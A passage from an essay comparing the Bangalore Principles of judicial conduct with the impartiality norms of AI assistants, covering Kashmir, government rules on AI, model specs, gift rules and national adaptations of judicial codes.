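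AI companies can reply, as the judges did, that they consult people from many countries. The European judges who read the Bangalore Draft got its title changed, its values reordered and several of its rules deleted. An AI company that invites comments from people in Nairobi and Lima could publish what it changed in response, so that they can see whether they had comparable influence.

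## The view that AI is unlike a judge because it has no home jurisdiction

Even if a company consults widely about its norms, someone still has to decide whether particular answers break them. Authorities in a judge's home jurisdiction do most of this for judges, but an AI assistant that answers people in Delhi, Lahore and Nairobi has no home jurisdiction. On this view, premise 3 of the argument from precedent fails because the Bangalore Principles set standards for conduct within an institution, and an assistant does not belong to one.

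The drafters assumed that each country had a judiciary to enforce the standards. According to the Judicial Integrity Group, the judges who met in Vienna in 2000 wanted standards that each national judiciary could enforce without the executive or the legislature. The preamble to the Bangalore Principles places "primary responsibility" for high standards with "the judiciary in each country". In 2007 the group worried that without procedures to implement them, the Principles would "remain mere aspirations".

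Rule 1.1 matters even more to the objection because it requires judges to decide on their own assessment of the facts and "in accordance with a conscientious understanding of the law". An impartial judge therefore starts from law that other people made, and much of the judge's impartiality is applying it the same way to both sides. The rule gives no guidance on how to decide impartially without law to start from.

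### What a judge's impartiality rests on

The International Association of Judicial Independence and World Peace, which publishes standards for national and international courts, lists five things that create a culture of judicial independence: institutions, constitutional protection, legislation, the courts' own case law, and ethical traditions with a code of conduct. The Bangalore Principles provide only the code of conduct. The table shows what an AI assistant has in place of the main items on that list.

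| Support | What a judge has | What an AI assistant has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A text that creates the court and limits the government's power over it | A norms document that the developer can rewrite |
| Law to apply | Statutes and, in common-law countries, binding past judgments | The developer's norms, plus instructions from businesses and users |
| Defined parties | Two sides, each able to answer the other | Usually one user, with the other side absent |
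| Reasons | A judgment that the parties can read and challenge | An explanation on request, which may not reflect how the system reached its answer |
| Appeal | A higher court that can reverse the decision | A complaint to the developer, or a second try with another assistant |
| Disciplinary body | A body, ideally independent of the government, that can punish or remove the judge | The developer, which can retrain or withdraw the system |

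The difference is probably greatest in the row on parties. Rule 1.2 requires judges to be independent of the parties before them, but the person who asks an assistant about a quarrel is usually one of the parties and also gives it instructions. Askell and Carlsmith name three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude), and users. If a tenant asks Claude about a dispute with a landlord, only the tenant is a principal. In a negotiation, Claude should act as a decent lawyer would, being honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

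Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and Askell and Carlsmith describe it as "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. National constitutions protect judges partly because the government of the day usually cannot change them alone, whereas Anthropic can change Claude's whenever it likes. The document does allow Claude to refuse, as a "conscientious objector", if Anthropic asks it to do something wrong. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the document's transparency but notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. A judge who put the justice ministry's interests ahead of the litigants' would violate independence, the first Bangalore value.

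Defenders of the comparison can answer that an assistant needs fewer safeguards than a judge because its answers bind nobody. A judge can send someone to prison, while a user can ignore an assistant or ask a different one. Researchers can also test an assistant for bias by asking it the same question a thousand times with only the names changed, which nobody can do to a judge. But the developer decides what to do about the results, and a user who thinks an answer was biased has no right to a hearing.

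### One question from three countries

Suppose users in Delhi, Lahore and Beijing each ask the same assistant which country Kashmir belongs to. India, Pakistan and China each control part of the former princely state, and India claims all of it. Pakistan holds that Kashmir's people should choose their future under UN resolutions from the 1940s, and its official map labels the Indian-held part as illegally occupied. China claims Aksai Chin, the high desert it controls.

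A judge in each of the three countries would start from that country's own law. An Indian judge would start from India's constitution, which lists Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh among the country's territories. A Pakistani judge would start from article 257 of Pakistan's constitution, which covers what happens when the people of the state decide to join Pakistan. A Chinese judge would treat Aksai Chin as Chinese. Their answers would conflict, but none of them would have broken the Bangalore Principles, because each would have applied the court's own law without favouring a litigant.

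The assistant first has to choose whose law to start from. International law does not settle the matter. India argues that its 1972 agreement with Pakistan to resolve disputes directly has replaced the UN resolutions, and Pakistan disagrees.

The assistant could tell each user what that user's government says, but then it would tell users in Delhi and Lahore opposite things, which hardly anyone would call neutral. It could decline to answer, which would leave all three users with whatever they had already heard at home. Or it could give everyone the same account of who controls each part, who claims it and why. The last option is clearly the best of these, and a good encyclopedia does much the same.

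Even the common account causes trouble when the assistant has to put it into words or draw it. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a map of India that differs from the official one, and Pakistan and China have their own mapping rules, so no single map would be legal in all three countries. The Indian government also regards Kashmir as an integral part of India and says the only open question is when Pakistan will leave the part it holds, so to an Indian who agrees, calling Kashmir "disputed" concedes half of Pakistan's case.

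The last step is dealing with complaints. An Indian judge whose ruling offended people in Lahore could cite the Indian constitution, but the developer of an AI assistant can cite only its own policy, and the offended user has nowhere to appeal.

### What governments demand

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article requires them to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, nationality and sex. The measures therefore require impartiality only within limits set by the government.

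Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, some of which concern China's political system and history. A provider therefore can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions.

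The US Constitution's protection of free speech makes it hard for the government to dictate what an assistant tells the public, but the government can choose which models it buys. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A developer may still build in a partisan judgment if users ask for it or can readily see it.

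In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts. Vendors have to supply documents, such as an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report bad answers. This is a fairly light burden. But the order defines neutrality oddly, because the only dogma it names is one that the administration's political opponents favour.

Rules for government buyers may also affect the product everyone else gets. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its "political even-handedness" as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* notes that the answers Anthropic rewards in training can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concludes that the company is bringing Claude into line with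 current American political demands. This is weak evidence of a motive, because Anthropic says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair, which a company might want under any president. However, Anthropic mainly had the American political spectrum in mind, and users in Lahore get the same Claude.

The European Union does not require assistants to be politically neutral. Its AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people, and treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. The Act is mostly about procedure, so it requires developers to look for harmful bias but does not specify what a fair answer about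 Kashmir would be.

One assistant could probably satisfy both the United States and the European Union, but it could hardly satisfy China as well, because Chinese censors would block a truthful answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so they have not had to resolve this conflict.

### What developers ask of their assistants

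Writing for Anthropic, Askell and Carlsmith liken Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people across deep political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its opinions. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Claude should state settled facts plainly. Operators can change the default, for example to get one-sided arguments for debating practice, whereas litigants cannot change a judge's duty of impartiality.

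The document also tells Claude not to help operators act illegally against users, for instance by discriminating unlawfully. Countries define unlawful discrimination differently. When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, Joanne Jang, who worked on it, told The Verge she hoped it would help people ask, if models should follow the law, "whose law?"

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new text is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that few people would disagree with these values and that they are "frequently in conflict".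 A sceptic would say much the same about the six Bangalore values.

He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. In courts, difficult cases are the ones people appeal, and other judges learn from the rulings what a general rule means.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the current Spec adds a default that models should follow relevant social and professional norms. This works well for manners, since an assistant can be more formal in Tokyo than in Sydney without misleading anybody, but badly for facts about a border. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully match it.

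OpenAI (2025) described neutrality in detail in the old Spec, which Mowshowitz considers similar in practice to the new one. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Human rights thus put some questions beyond argument for the model, a little as a constitution does for a judge.

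One of OpenAI's examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why local people trust jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings fall short of human rights standards, while a bad one says that modern courts should probably replace them. OpenAI also regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "a form of agenda", because it favours the status quo.

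Under a rule in the same document, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This would be difficult to apply to Kashmir, because the level of acceptance depends on whom one counts. The Indian view would get most of the answer if only Indians were counted, and very little if only Pakistanis were. Counting both populations together would hardly be a fair way to settle a border, because it would favour India, which has nearly six times as many people.

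### Versions for particular countries

A developer can also give different countries different products. Google Maps, for example, has shown Kashmir with a solid Indian border to users in India and with dotted lines to users elsewhere. In May 2025 OpenAI began a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments a ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture. Some of its agreements are less ambitious, such as the one announced with Chile in November 2026, which is about using AI in public administration, training civil servants and helping start-ups.

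OpenAI has promised that localization in its consumer products will never override any principle above a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, except to comply with the law. It has also promised to be open about significant changes made because of local laws. According to Mowshowitz, these commitments, which OpenAI calls red lines, are the same in the Spec's 2026 version.

The rules in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec protect less against local pressure than they seem to. The rule requiring an objective point of view ranked above a guideline, so a version of ChatGPT localized for India should not take India's side on Kashmir merely to please the host country. But the principle that no topic is off limits was only a guideline, so the local version could avoid the subject. If the law required it to take a side, the exception for legal compliance would apply, and the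 user would only be told that something had changed.

The International Association of Judicial Independence and World Peace dealt with a similar problem when it wrote universal standards for courts with different traditions. It accepts that some countries may justifiably depart from the standards, but not when the main motive is to interfere with judicial independence. A developer that adapted this test might accept Germany's ban on Holocaust denial but reject an order to conceal a massacre. However, someone has to judge the government's motives, and a company that wants to keep selling in the country is poorly placed to do so.

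### Judges without a country

Some judges also have no home jurisdiction, and they still have codes of ethics. The judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) come from many countries and do not serve under any one country's legal system. In 2003 a workshop for international judges, run by Brandeis University in Massachusetts, worked from the Bangalore text. In 2004 a study group of the International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, issued the Burgh House Principles on the independence of international judges. The ICC's judges adopted their own code in 2005 and amended it in 2021.

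The international texts keep much the same values but adapt the rules to a different job. International judges have often worked for governments, so the Burgh House Principles bar them from cases involving any party they have advised or represented in the previous three years. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, unusually allows judges to sit in cases involving their own country, and a state with no national on the bench may appoint a judge for that case. The court balances national loyalties instead of trying to exclude them. A developer could similarly have Indian and Pakistani reviewers work together on the answer about Kashmir.

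This is a good reply to the objection in its simplest form, since it shows that impartiality norms do not need a national legal order and that the Bangalore text was useful to judges who worked outside one. But international judges still work within a legal order, which states created by treaty. The Rome Statute, which set up the ICC and has about 120 member states, specifies which law the judges apply and in what order, and it provides for appeals. If a party challenges a judge's impartiality, the other judges decide whether that judge must leave the case. Member states can remove a judge by a two-thirds vote if two-thirds of the other judges recommend it. The ICC therefore has an entry for every row of the table. Its 2005 code could be advisory because the treaty had already dealt with the most serious matters.

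State consent also limits what international courts may decide. In 1999 Pakistan sued India at the International Court of Justice for shooting down a naval aircraft. The court ruled the next year that it could not hear the case, because India had not accepted its jurisdiction over disputes with other Commonwealth countries. The court would also need India's consent to rule on Kashmir. AI assistants answer questions about Kashmir every day without either government's consent.

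A company can build some of the missing supports itself. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, set up an Oversight Board that hears users' appeals over posts the company has removed or left up. The board publishes its reasons, draws on international human rights law and can overrule the company in individual cases. A similar body could hear complaints that an assistant favours one side in the Kashmir dispute, and its decisions would gradually supply the difficult examples that Mowshowitz finds lacking in the Spec. But its authority would come from the company, and people in India, Pakistan and Kashmir would have had no say in creating it.

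## Gifts, hospitality and duties to kin

Whether a present from a neighbour is good manners or a bribe depends partly on local custom. The Bangalore Principles had to allow for such customs without letting a judge excuse any gift as customary.

### The three gift rules

Rule 4.14 bars judges and their families from asking for or accepting gifts, bequests, loans or favours connected with anything the judge does or fails to do in their official duties. Under rule 4.15, a judge must not knowingly let court staff do the same, since a clerk who controls hearing dates could also be bribed. Rule 4.16 allows a token gift "as appropriate to the occasion", provided nobody could reasonably think it was meant to influence the judge or see it as a sign of partiality.

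Custom matters mainly under 4.16. Suppose a farmer wins a land case and brings the judge a goat in thanks. The goat is for something the judge did in court, so 4.14 forbids it, even if the farmer's neighbours would think it rude to come empty-handed. If the farmer instead brings the goat to a wedding at the judge's house, where every other family in the village also brings one, 4.16 might allow it.

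UNODC's Commentary makes this boundary less clear. It advises a judge who has conducted a marriage to refuse a health-club subscription, which could look like a fee for a public function, but says a bottle of whisky or a couple of compact discs "would probably cause no offence". On a strict reading, 4.14 forbids the whisky too if it is a thank-you for the ceremony, so UNODC seems to allow an inexpensive gift that the rule bans regardless of price. The example also depends on local custom, since whisky would cause far more trouble in Riyadh than a health-club subscription.

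The Commentary also exempts "ordinary social hospitality" of a kind common in the judge's community, if it is modest and has no business purpose. For doubtful invitations, it suggests asking whether the host is an old friend or a recent acquaintance, whether the gathering is large or intimate, and whether anyone there has a case before the judge. A judge in any country can ask these questions, though what counts as modest will differ from place to place.

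Countries disagree about gifts, but not along the line between common and civil law. The working party of the Consultative Council of European Judges, which objected to much else under propriety, found the ban on gifts "generally acceptable" and did not object to the allowance for token ones. The Hague meeting renumbered both rules and added the one on court staff. The Draft had allowed a "small token gift". The final text omits "small", although the Judicial Integrity Group's list of amendments does not record the change.

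### Whom "family" covers

The Hague judges also reworded the definition of a judge's family without changing whom it covers. Apart from the judge's partner, children and children's spouses, it includes only people who live in the household, so a live-in cook counts as family but a brother who lives across the road doesn't.

This suits a society in which people's strongest duties are to those they live with. In much of Africa and the Pacific, duties extend well beyond the household. A nephew may expect an uncle with a salary to pay his school fees, and a whole village may regard a judge as its representative in the capital. A litigant could try to please a judge by helping the judge's nephew, and 4.14 would not clearly cover this unless the help was really a favour to the judge.

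The Principles cover wider kin through general standards. Rule 4.8 forbids judges to let "family, social or other relationships" improperly influence them, and a reasonable observer might well expect a judge to withdraw from a clansman's case. The definition of "family" governs the more exact rules, such as the one against hearing a case in which a family member represents a litigant. The Hague judges removed that rule's exceptions for necessity and exceptional circumstances, so a definition broad enough to include a clan would have left some courts hardly able to sit.

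The final definition of a judge also omits the Draft's express mention of members of "customary or village courts", the judges most likely to have relatives appear before them. The new wording, "any person exercising judicial power", probably still covers them.

*Codes of Judicial Conduct in the Pacific* (Pillans, 2011) describes how Niue, Tuvalu and Kiribati adapted the Principles. Pillans, a consultant, drew up the codes with lay judges. Niue had about 1,000 adults eligible to vote and six local judges, who usually sat in threes. If they withdrew, the case might have to wait for a judge to visit from New Zealand, which happened about twice a year. Under Niue's code, judges should therefore stay out of cases involving near relatives, close friends and employers, but should not withdraw merely because they know somebody. The code also specifies that the observer whose view counts is "a reasonable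 member of the community", and lets judges consider that community's values and customs.

In Tuvalu, a magistrate should not decide a case about land belonging to the magistrate's own *kaitasi*, a kin group that holds land in common. The Principles do not mention such groups, but any lawyer would understand the rule, because the magistrate has a share in the land. Under Tuvalu's code, magistrates may also refer a case to the Senior Magistrate if the rank of a litigant, such as the pastor or the pastor's wife, might compromise them.

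Local definitions of family can be narrower or wider than the one in the Bangalore Principles. In Kiribati's code, "family" means only the judge's spouse and children, though a separate rule bars judges from cases involving close friends and workmates. Vanuatu's *Leadership Code* (2006), which applies to the country's leaders, includes brothers, sisters, nephews, nieces and children adopted by custom.

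Pillans met no dissent from the six Bangalore values in any of the three countries, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The magistrates greatly respected what they took to be experience from a superior system, and Pillans worried about putting words into their mouths. The workshops also reached only 33 of Tuvalu's 88 island magistrates and 18 of about 140 in Kiribati.

### Amounts and exceptions

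Some countries have replaced "token" with a sum of money, and others have written custom into the rule itself.

| Rule | Gifts it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bangalore Principles, rule 4.16 | Token gifts that suit the occasion | No amount |
| Indonesia's judicial code, 2009 | Gifts from relatives and friends at weddings, religious holidays, traditional ceremonies and the like | 500,000 rupiah |
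| Nigeria's constitution, 1999 | Personal gifts from relatives and friends | Whatever custom recognises |
| Kenya's Leadership and Integrity Act, 2012, with regulations of 2015 | Courtesy gifts, other than money, received in an official capacity | 20,000 shillings |
| Niue's and Tuvalu's judicial codes, 2011 | Gifts that could not possibly look like an attempt to gain favour | No amount |

Indonesia's limit was worth about 45 US dollars when the Supreme Court and the Judicial Commission agreed on it. It was still part of the rules in 2026, when Pengadilan Agama Kebumen's *Artikel Anti Korupsi Anti Gratifikasi Pengelolaaan Benturan Kepentingan* (2026), an article from a religious court in Java, cited the 2009 code alongside a newer regulation on gratuities. Indonesian prices have nearly doubled since the limit was set, so the real value of the permitted wedding present has fallen by almost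 half without any decision to lower it. Rules for other Indonesian officials have been more generous. Under a 2019 regulation, they could keep up to a million rupiah from each guest at a family ceremony, such as a circumcision or tooth-filing, without reporting it.

Indonesia's criminal law on gifts is much harsher than these allowances. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Court Holds Socialization on Anticorruption Culture* (2021), Indonesia, a civil-law country, took its criminal provisions on gratuities from a 1997 act in Malaysia, its common-law neighbour. The provisions reverse the burden of proof, so an official who has received a large gift must show that it was not a bribe.

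The exceptions have not stopped enforcement of the code. VOI's *KY Proposes 25 Judges To Be Sanctioned* (2025) reports that the Judicial Commission proposed sanctions against 25 judges in the first four months of 2025, including severe sanctions against four, though the total covers every kind of breach. A former head of the Surabaya District Court received seven years in prison for bribes and illegal gifts, which no exception for family ceremonies would have covered.

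Nigeria's rule relies most on custom. Judges and other officials may accept personal gifts "to such extent and on such occasions as are recognised by custom", but anything they receive at a public ceremony belongs to their institution. A standard based on custom adjusts to inflation and regional habits, but a judge accused of taking too much can call a witness to say that custom allows it. Kenya's limit of 20,000 shillings, about 200 US dollars in 2015, is easy to check but fairly arbitrary.

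Niue and Tuvalu are Pacific societies known for ceremonial exchange, yet under their codes judges are to refuse a gift if there is "any possibility" that it might look like currying favour, which is stricter than paragraph 4.16 of the Bangalore Principles. For traditional gifts, Tuvalu's code refers magistrates to the country's Leadership Code Act. The contents list in PacLII's *Leadership Code Act* (2022) shows one section on "Gifts in accordance with custom" and another on declaring gifts. A further section, quoted in International IDEA's *Are there provisions for conflict of interests for candidates and/or elected officials*, bars leaders from taking loans or other benefits from anyone, apart from ordinary commercial loans.

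Such allowances exist in the United States as well as in poorer or more traditional countries. An ethics panel in Oklahoma let judges accept an inexpensive Christmas present, such as a tie or a book, from a lawyer who gave something similar to every judge in the courthouse, according to its opinion on Leagle. The panel also allowed homemade cookies, but not season tickets or free cruises, according to the text on FindLaw. Indonesia, by contrast, puts lawyers first on its list of people from whom a judge may not accept presents.

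American states differ too. The National Center for State Courts' *what gifts may judges family members accept* notes that Kentucky permits "customary expressions of sympathy", and that North Dakota allows testimonials only from professional legal organisations interested in promoting justice. American disciplinary bodies nevertheless share the same test. The National Center for State Courts' *Ethics & gifts* explains that a judge can break the rules by accepting something that looks improper, even without intending to favour anyone.

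### What a qadi could keep

Classical Muslim jurists worked on the same problem and found a better test than most modern codes have. They began with a story about one of Muhammad's tax collectors, who returned and said that part of what he had brought was for the treasury and part had been given to him as a gift. Muhammad asked why he had not stayed in his parents' house to see whether anyone would bring him gifts there.

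The Hanafi school had rules on which gifts a judge could accept, which al-Marghinani set out in the twelfth century in the *Hidaya*, a standard manual. A qadi could accept presents from close relatives, because refusing them would damage the ties of kinship, and from people who had given him presents before his appointment. He had to refuse gifts from either group if the giver had a case before him. He also could not accept more than an old friend usually gave, although some later jurists allowed a proportionate increase if the friend had grown richer.

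The same reasoning applied to hospitality. A qadi could attend a public banquet but not a private one. A banquet was private if the host would have cancelled it if he knew the qadi was not coming. UNODC's questions about old friends and large gatherings resemble these rules, though the Commentary does not cite the rules.

The threshold here is the giver's own past behaviour, so the rule works for rich and poor, in a city or a village, and nobody has to update a monetary limit. It is hard to enforce, because an outsider seldom knows what a merchant sent the judge ten years ago. It also lets a family that has always given lavishly continue to do so. Rule 4.14 of the Bangalore Principles treats the judge's family as people through whom someone might pass a bribe, whereas the Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani saw them as givers with an innocent reason to give.

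### When a favour is a duty

All these rules assume that a judge can decently refuse. Jean-Pierre Olivier de Sardan, an anthropologist who has worked mostly in Niger, explained why this may be difficult in "A moral economy of corruption in Africa?" (1999). Small gifts accompany many everyday dealings there, and giving nothing in return for a service can seem mean. An official also belongs to several networks of relatives, neighbours, old classmates and people from the same village, all of whom expect help. Anyone who has done well is expected to share the proceeds. The family therefore sees an official who refuses a cousin's request as selfish and ungrateful rather than admirably impartial, and the shame falls on close relatives as well.

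If this is right, a rule like 4.14 requires much more of some judges than of others. A judge in Niamey who turns down a cousin may lose the people who would look after him in old age, while a judge in Oslo would lose only a little goodwill. Family loyalty had even greater weight in Chinese thought, and Chinese governments dealt with it by moving officials away from their families.

Olivier de Sardan sought to explain corruption without excusing it, and he observed that people who practise it also denounce it constantly. Surveys support this last observation. In 2005 and 2006, the African polling network Afrobarometer asked people in 18 countries about an official who gives a job to an unqualified relative, and about one who demands a favour or extra payment for a service that is part of the job. Respondents could call the conduct not wrong, wrong but understandable, or wrong and punishable.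 Clear majorities chose the last answer in both cases. The countries surveyed included Benin, Mali and Senegal, but not Niger.

These answers count strongly against the claim that bans on such favours are foreign to African morality. But the questions described fairly blatant cases, a demand and the appointment of someone unqualified, rather than a gift like the farmer's goat. People may also sincerely condemn a practice and still take part because they expect everyone else to, and a family that stops giving presents gains nothing if its opponents carry on. The surveys therefore support the ban in 4.14 but provide little evidence about which gifts count as token, which the Principles leave to local judgment anyway.

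A clear limit may even help the judge whom Olivier de Sardan describes, because it is easier to tell a cousin "the code does not let me" than "I would rather not". UNODC requires judges to explain the rules to relatives in their household, and judges could usefully explain them to many other relatives too.

### A fixed test and a local threshold

The gift rules that work best have two parts. One is a test that stays the same everywhere, which is whether the person would have given the present if the recipient were not a judge. The other is a threshold that varies from place to place, such as a sum of money, a list of ceremonies or a list of relatives. Custom can move the threshold, but it cannot replace the test, or a judge could defend thank-you presents from litigants by saying that everybody gives them. It also matters that the judge receiving the gift does not set the threshold. In Indonesia,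 the Supreme Court and the Judicial Commission set it, and in the three Pacific states the chief justices approved the codes.

An AI assistant doesn't receive gifts, but its developer receives money. Suppose a hotel chain pays the developer, and a user then asks the assistant where to stay in Nairobi. The test, which carries over easily, is whether the assistant would have recommended the same hotel without the payment. The developer can find out by comparing the assistant's recommendations with and without the payment.

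The threshold is harder to set. Someone has to decide how clearly a developer must label a paid recommendation, and which companies count as its "family" when a user asks about them. Subsidiaries surely do, but it is less clear whether a large investor or a supplier of computing power does. A developer that answered these questions alone would be like a judge setting their own gift limit. Many countries already have regulators that decide how advertisers must label paid content. They could also set the local threshold for assistants, as long as they could not allow a hidden payment to change the answer.

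When giving advice about human officials, the assistant often needs no threshold of its own. If a user in Jakarta asks what to give a cousin who is a judge and is getting married, the Indonesian courts have already set the threshold, and the assistant should tell the user what it is. Many other customs have no such official rule. For example, no court or regulator in Lagos has decided how hard an assistant should push when a user wants help asking an uncle in a ministry for a job. A developer could put such cases to a panel of Nigerians and publish their answers, but the developer would still choose who sits on the panel.

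## How national judiciaries adapted the Principles

The drafters expected each country to turn the Bangalore Principles into a code of its own, so judges everywhere can claim to uphold the same text while following quite different rules. The national codes are better evidence of whether this has happened than government reports are.

### What fourteen governments reported

Fourteen states sent the UN their views for its 2007 report. According to the UN, Belarus, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Mexico, the Philippines, Slovenia and Venezuela reported compliance, while Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Ecuador and Namibia were still reviewing their rules.

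In Belarus the president appointed most judges and could dismiss them. In Venezuela, less than three years later, police arrested Judge María Lourdes Afiuni for releasing a banker from pre-trial detention, and President Hugo Chávez called on television for her to get 30 years in prison. Both governments may have answered truthfully, because they were reporting on written rules, which can be excellent even where judges are afraid.

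"Complied" also covered very different arrangements. The Philippines had adopted nearly the whole text, while Germany had no national code of judicial ethics and relied on its statutes. I would take the replies as evidence only that 14 countries, none of them purely common-law, welcomed a text that common-law judges had drafted.

### Belize and the superseded Draft

On 31 March 2003, Belize's judiciary adopted what the Judicial Integrity Group calls a "mirror image" of the Bangalore Draft. Judges at The Hague had revised the Draft four months earlier, so Belize started with an outdated version.

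Belize's first code of judicial conduct dates from 2003. Channel 5 Belize's *Judiciary adopts code of ethics* (2003) reported the code's presentation on 3 April 2003 and quoted its ban on party membership, and the catalogue entry for UNODC's *Belize Code of Judicial Conduct and Etiquette* (2003) gives the same year. Blenman, Belize's chief justice, dates the code to April 2005 in *Safeguarding judicial integrity in the age of social media and artificial intelligence*, but this is probably a slip.

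At the presentation, Abdulai Conteh, then chief justice, gave his own reading of propriety. He told reporters that a judge might get drunk at a cocktail party now and then, because "every dog is allowed a bite," but that one who did it frequently was unfit for office.

Belize replaced the code on 2 December 2024. The preface to the Judiciary of Belize's *Code of Judicial Conduct and Etiquette* (2024) lists the Bangalore Principles among its sources, but most of the text still comes from the Draft. Propriety is still the first of seven values and accountability the last. The preamble still calls public acceptance "the real source of judicial power", which European judges had thought could be dangerous. The code also includes the duty to sit and the rule on parties' consent. Its ban on party politics now also covers buying tickets for party dinners.

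The drafters did take some provisions from the final text, including the rule that judges must be free, and appear free, from improper influence by the executive and legislature. They also expanded the list of situations in which a judge must withdraw, from three examples to nine. One of the nine covers anyone within the third degree of relationship to the judge or the judge's spouse, so an uncle now counts even if he lives outside the judge's household.

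Other material came from Belize's neighbours. The preface credits the Caribbean Court of Justice and the Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court, where Blenman used to sit. The Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court's *Code of Judicial Conduct* (2021) opens with the same human rights guarantees as the Bangalore preamble, so some of the Principles may have reached Belize second-hand. Combining these sources left repeated rules in Belize's text. A rule about joining groups appears three times, and the rule on parties' consent appears twice, once for "a judge" and once for "a judicial officer".

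The Cayman Islands Judicial and Legal Services Commission issued its *Judicial Code of Conduct* (2024) six days before Belize's code took effect, and founded it on the "commonly-accepted values" of the Principles. Two decades after the Hague meeting, jurisdictions were still using both the Draft and its replacement to write new codes.

### The Philippines, 2004 and 2025

Two justices of the Supreme Court of the Philippines, including the chief justice, attended the Hague meeting, and the court adopted the resulting Principles on 27 April 2004. The preamble to its *Code of Judicial Conduct* (2004) describes them as intended to be "the Universal Declaration of Judicial Standards applicable in all judiciaries", although no UN body had given them that title.

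The American Bar Association called the Philippine code "virtually identical" to the Principles, which is fair for the values but less so for the rules. The Philippine court required judges to withdraw if a litigant was a relative within the sixth civil degree, which includes second cousins. It also restored a consent rule, which the Hague meeting had deleted from the Draft with the Philippine chief justice present. The Philippine version was narrower than the Draft's because the parties and their lawyers all had to agree in writing that the reason for withdrawing was immaterial or unsubstantial.

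The court approved a replacement, the Code of Judicial Conduct and Accountability, on 11 November 2025. Its public statements list the same values except for one. The statement in GMA News' *SC approves code of conduct and accountability for judges, justices* includes integrity, while the one in Manila Bulletin's *SC enforces updated Codes of Conduct and Accountability for justices, judges* (2026) includes fidelity instead. The later list is probably the better guide, because the court issued it when judges swore their new oaths, and because the court's 2023 code for lawyers also has a heading for fidelity and none for integrity. Judges still have a duty to be honest despite the change of heading.

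Accountability matters more, because the new code, unlike the Principles, sets out offences and penalties. Rosario (2026) explains in *Anonymous v. Judge Elmer R. Bernardo* that the penalties derive from Rule 140, a separate disciplinary rule that the code superseded. Philippine judges can now find their ethical duties and the penalties for breaching them in one document.

The court applied it in two decisions on 4 February 2026. Judge Bernardo had damaged two of his neighbours' cars with a piece of wood and a stone at about 2:30 a.m. He said he had been aiming at a cat-sized rodent. The court did not believe him, and added that throwing things near parked cars would have been improper even if his account were true. It fined him 50,001 pesos.

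In some cases, the other judge had announced only the outcome by video link and released the written decision three to eleven months later. A disciplinary board recommended dismissal. Lazaro-Javier (2026), writing for the majority in *Anonymous vs. Hon. Jacinto M. Dela Cruz, Jr*, cited the pandemic, deaths in the judge's family and his remorse, and imposed a fine of 25,500 pesos, half the normal minimum. One justice dissented because he thought the penalty too light.

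The Consultative Council of European Judges opposes using an ethics code this way, and the worry is that a duty as vague as propriety becomes an offence. Judge Bernardo's case does little to support that worry, because hardly any judiciary would tolerate what he did. A case in which a judge was punished under the same duty for an unpopular opinion would be a better test.

### The same values with different legal force

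Scotland, Ireland and Uganda all kept the six values, but a judge who ignores them faces different consequences in each.

Scotland's Statement of Principles of Judicial Ethics (2010) is guidance. Its introduction, which the Judicial Integrity Group quotes, says that Scottish judges had kept high standards "without the benefit of written guidance" but that other jurisdictions now had such guidance. It also repeats the mistaken claim that the UN Commission on Human Rights had endorsed the Bangalore Principles.

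Ireland put the values into a statute, the Judicial Council Act 2019, and its new Judicial Council adopted detailed guidelines in February 2022. Under the Act, misconduct requires a departure from accepted standards that also brings the administration of justice into disrepute. A breach of the guidelines is therefore relevant to discipline but does not automatically lead to it, which is what the European working party had wanted in 2002.

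Uganda's judiciary adopted its code in 2003 under Benjamin Odoki, who had taken part in the meetings in Vienna and Bangalore. Regulations made in 2005 made breaking the code a disciplinary offence.

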